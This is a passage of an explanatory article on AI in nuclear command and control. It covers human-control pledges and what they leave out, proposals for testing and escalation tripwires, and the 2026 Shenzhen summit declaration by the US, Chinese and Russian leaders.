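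International support has been broad but less consistent among the nuclear powers. Bugos mentions American guidelines on military AI from February 2023, which included human control over nuclear use. The United States left that clause out of the final version that November. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, by a large majority, a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but several nuclear powers voted against it.

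The promise is popular partly because the countries that made it gave up little. They had no declared plan to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, so they lost only the option of threatening to do so. Russia, which has not made the promise, might have to give up more because of Perimeter. Outsiders could not check whether a country was keeping its word, because inspectors might see an officer with a launch key but not whether software could bypass the officer.

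### What those promises leave out

A promise about the decision to launch covers only the last step in a long process. Before the president decides, software may already have classified a satellite signal as a missile, merged it with radar data and estimated how likely the attack is to be real. It may also have summarised the intelligence on the enemy's intentions and drafted the options. The United States could therefore keep its promise even if the president ordered a launch because of a false alarm.

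A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions does not cover conventional operations. The chatbot error that nearly sent American forces aboard a Chinese ship would not have broken such a pledge, because no one was deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The same is true of software that recommends a strike on a radar without recognising that the radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles. Humans approve the strike, and humans in the country that owns the radar decide how to respond, but the conflict can still become nuclear.

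A broader promise would also cover warning and intelligence. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made one when it said that a human would stay in the loop for actions critical to *informing* a president's decision as well as carrying it out. But this could mean that an officer checks the original sensor data, or only that an officer reads the software's summary before passing it on. A later administration can also drop the policy.

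Testing rules would deal more directly with errors that occur before the final decision. The Pentagon's 2020 principles require its AI to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, but Klare complained that the 2022 plan for applying them mostly repeated them. Bugos suggested running the old and new nuclear command systems side by side until the new one had a long record of matching the old one. Engineers could investigate every difference between their outputs without waiting for a serious false alarm.

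Bugos also saw a reason for rivals to cooperate on testing warning software. The United States is safer if Russian and Chinese software works, since a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could lead to an attack on American cities. The three countries could share testing methods without sharing the software itself. They might still hold back the most useful lessons, because describing how a warning system failed could show an enemy how to make it fail again.

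The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House, proposed "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop software from escalating a conflict in certain situations until a human stepped in. Klare reports a similar suggestion by Scharre, based on the rules that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast. But nobody can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange can halt all trading at once. A military that paused its own software might expect the enemy to keep going, so it would be tempted to set the tripwire where it would rarely stop anything.

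Removing the pressure to decide quickly would protect against both human and software errors. Bugos proposed that countries give up launch on warning, or that the United States reduce or eliminate its silo-based missiles. Of the two, other governments could verify only the missile cuts, because they could see the empty silos. Giving up launch on warning would be easier for the United States, which has secure submarines, than for a country without them.

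### The Shenzhen declaration

President Trump met President Xi and President Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first three-way summit of the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Their statement, which the Chinese government published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. In the last, they say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

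The sentence about nuclear war comes from a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. The five long-established nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, but as Croucher pointed out, it has no date, venue or agenda. The declaration sets no limits on weapons and does not mention hypersonic missiles, AI or attacks on nuclear command. Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that analysts had not expected a major arms control agreement.

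Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. He did not say what they would be, and they may have nothing to do with the military. After Trump's visit to China in May, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", which would include terrorists and criminals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*.

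China showed one small sign of movement on arms control. It has long refused to discuss the subject until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, and the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks did not repeat that condition. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for an end to the Chinese build-up, so China may not have dropped the demand.

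Russian officials gave different accounts of what would happen next. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that a formal dialogue would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. He did say that the summit might bring detailed discussion closer. On 25 November, Putin's foreign policy adviser, Yuri Ushakov, said the three foreign ministries would continue working on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. By early December, no date for talks had been publicly reported.

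Ryabkov also said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Klare and Bugos would probably agree. But talks that include conventional missiles and military software would be much harder to finish than talks about warheads, and the three governments have not yet agreed to start either kind.
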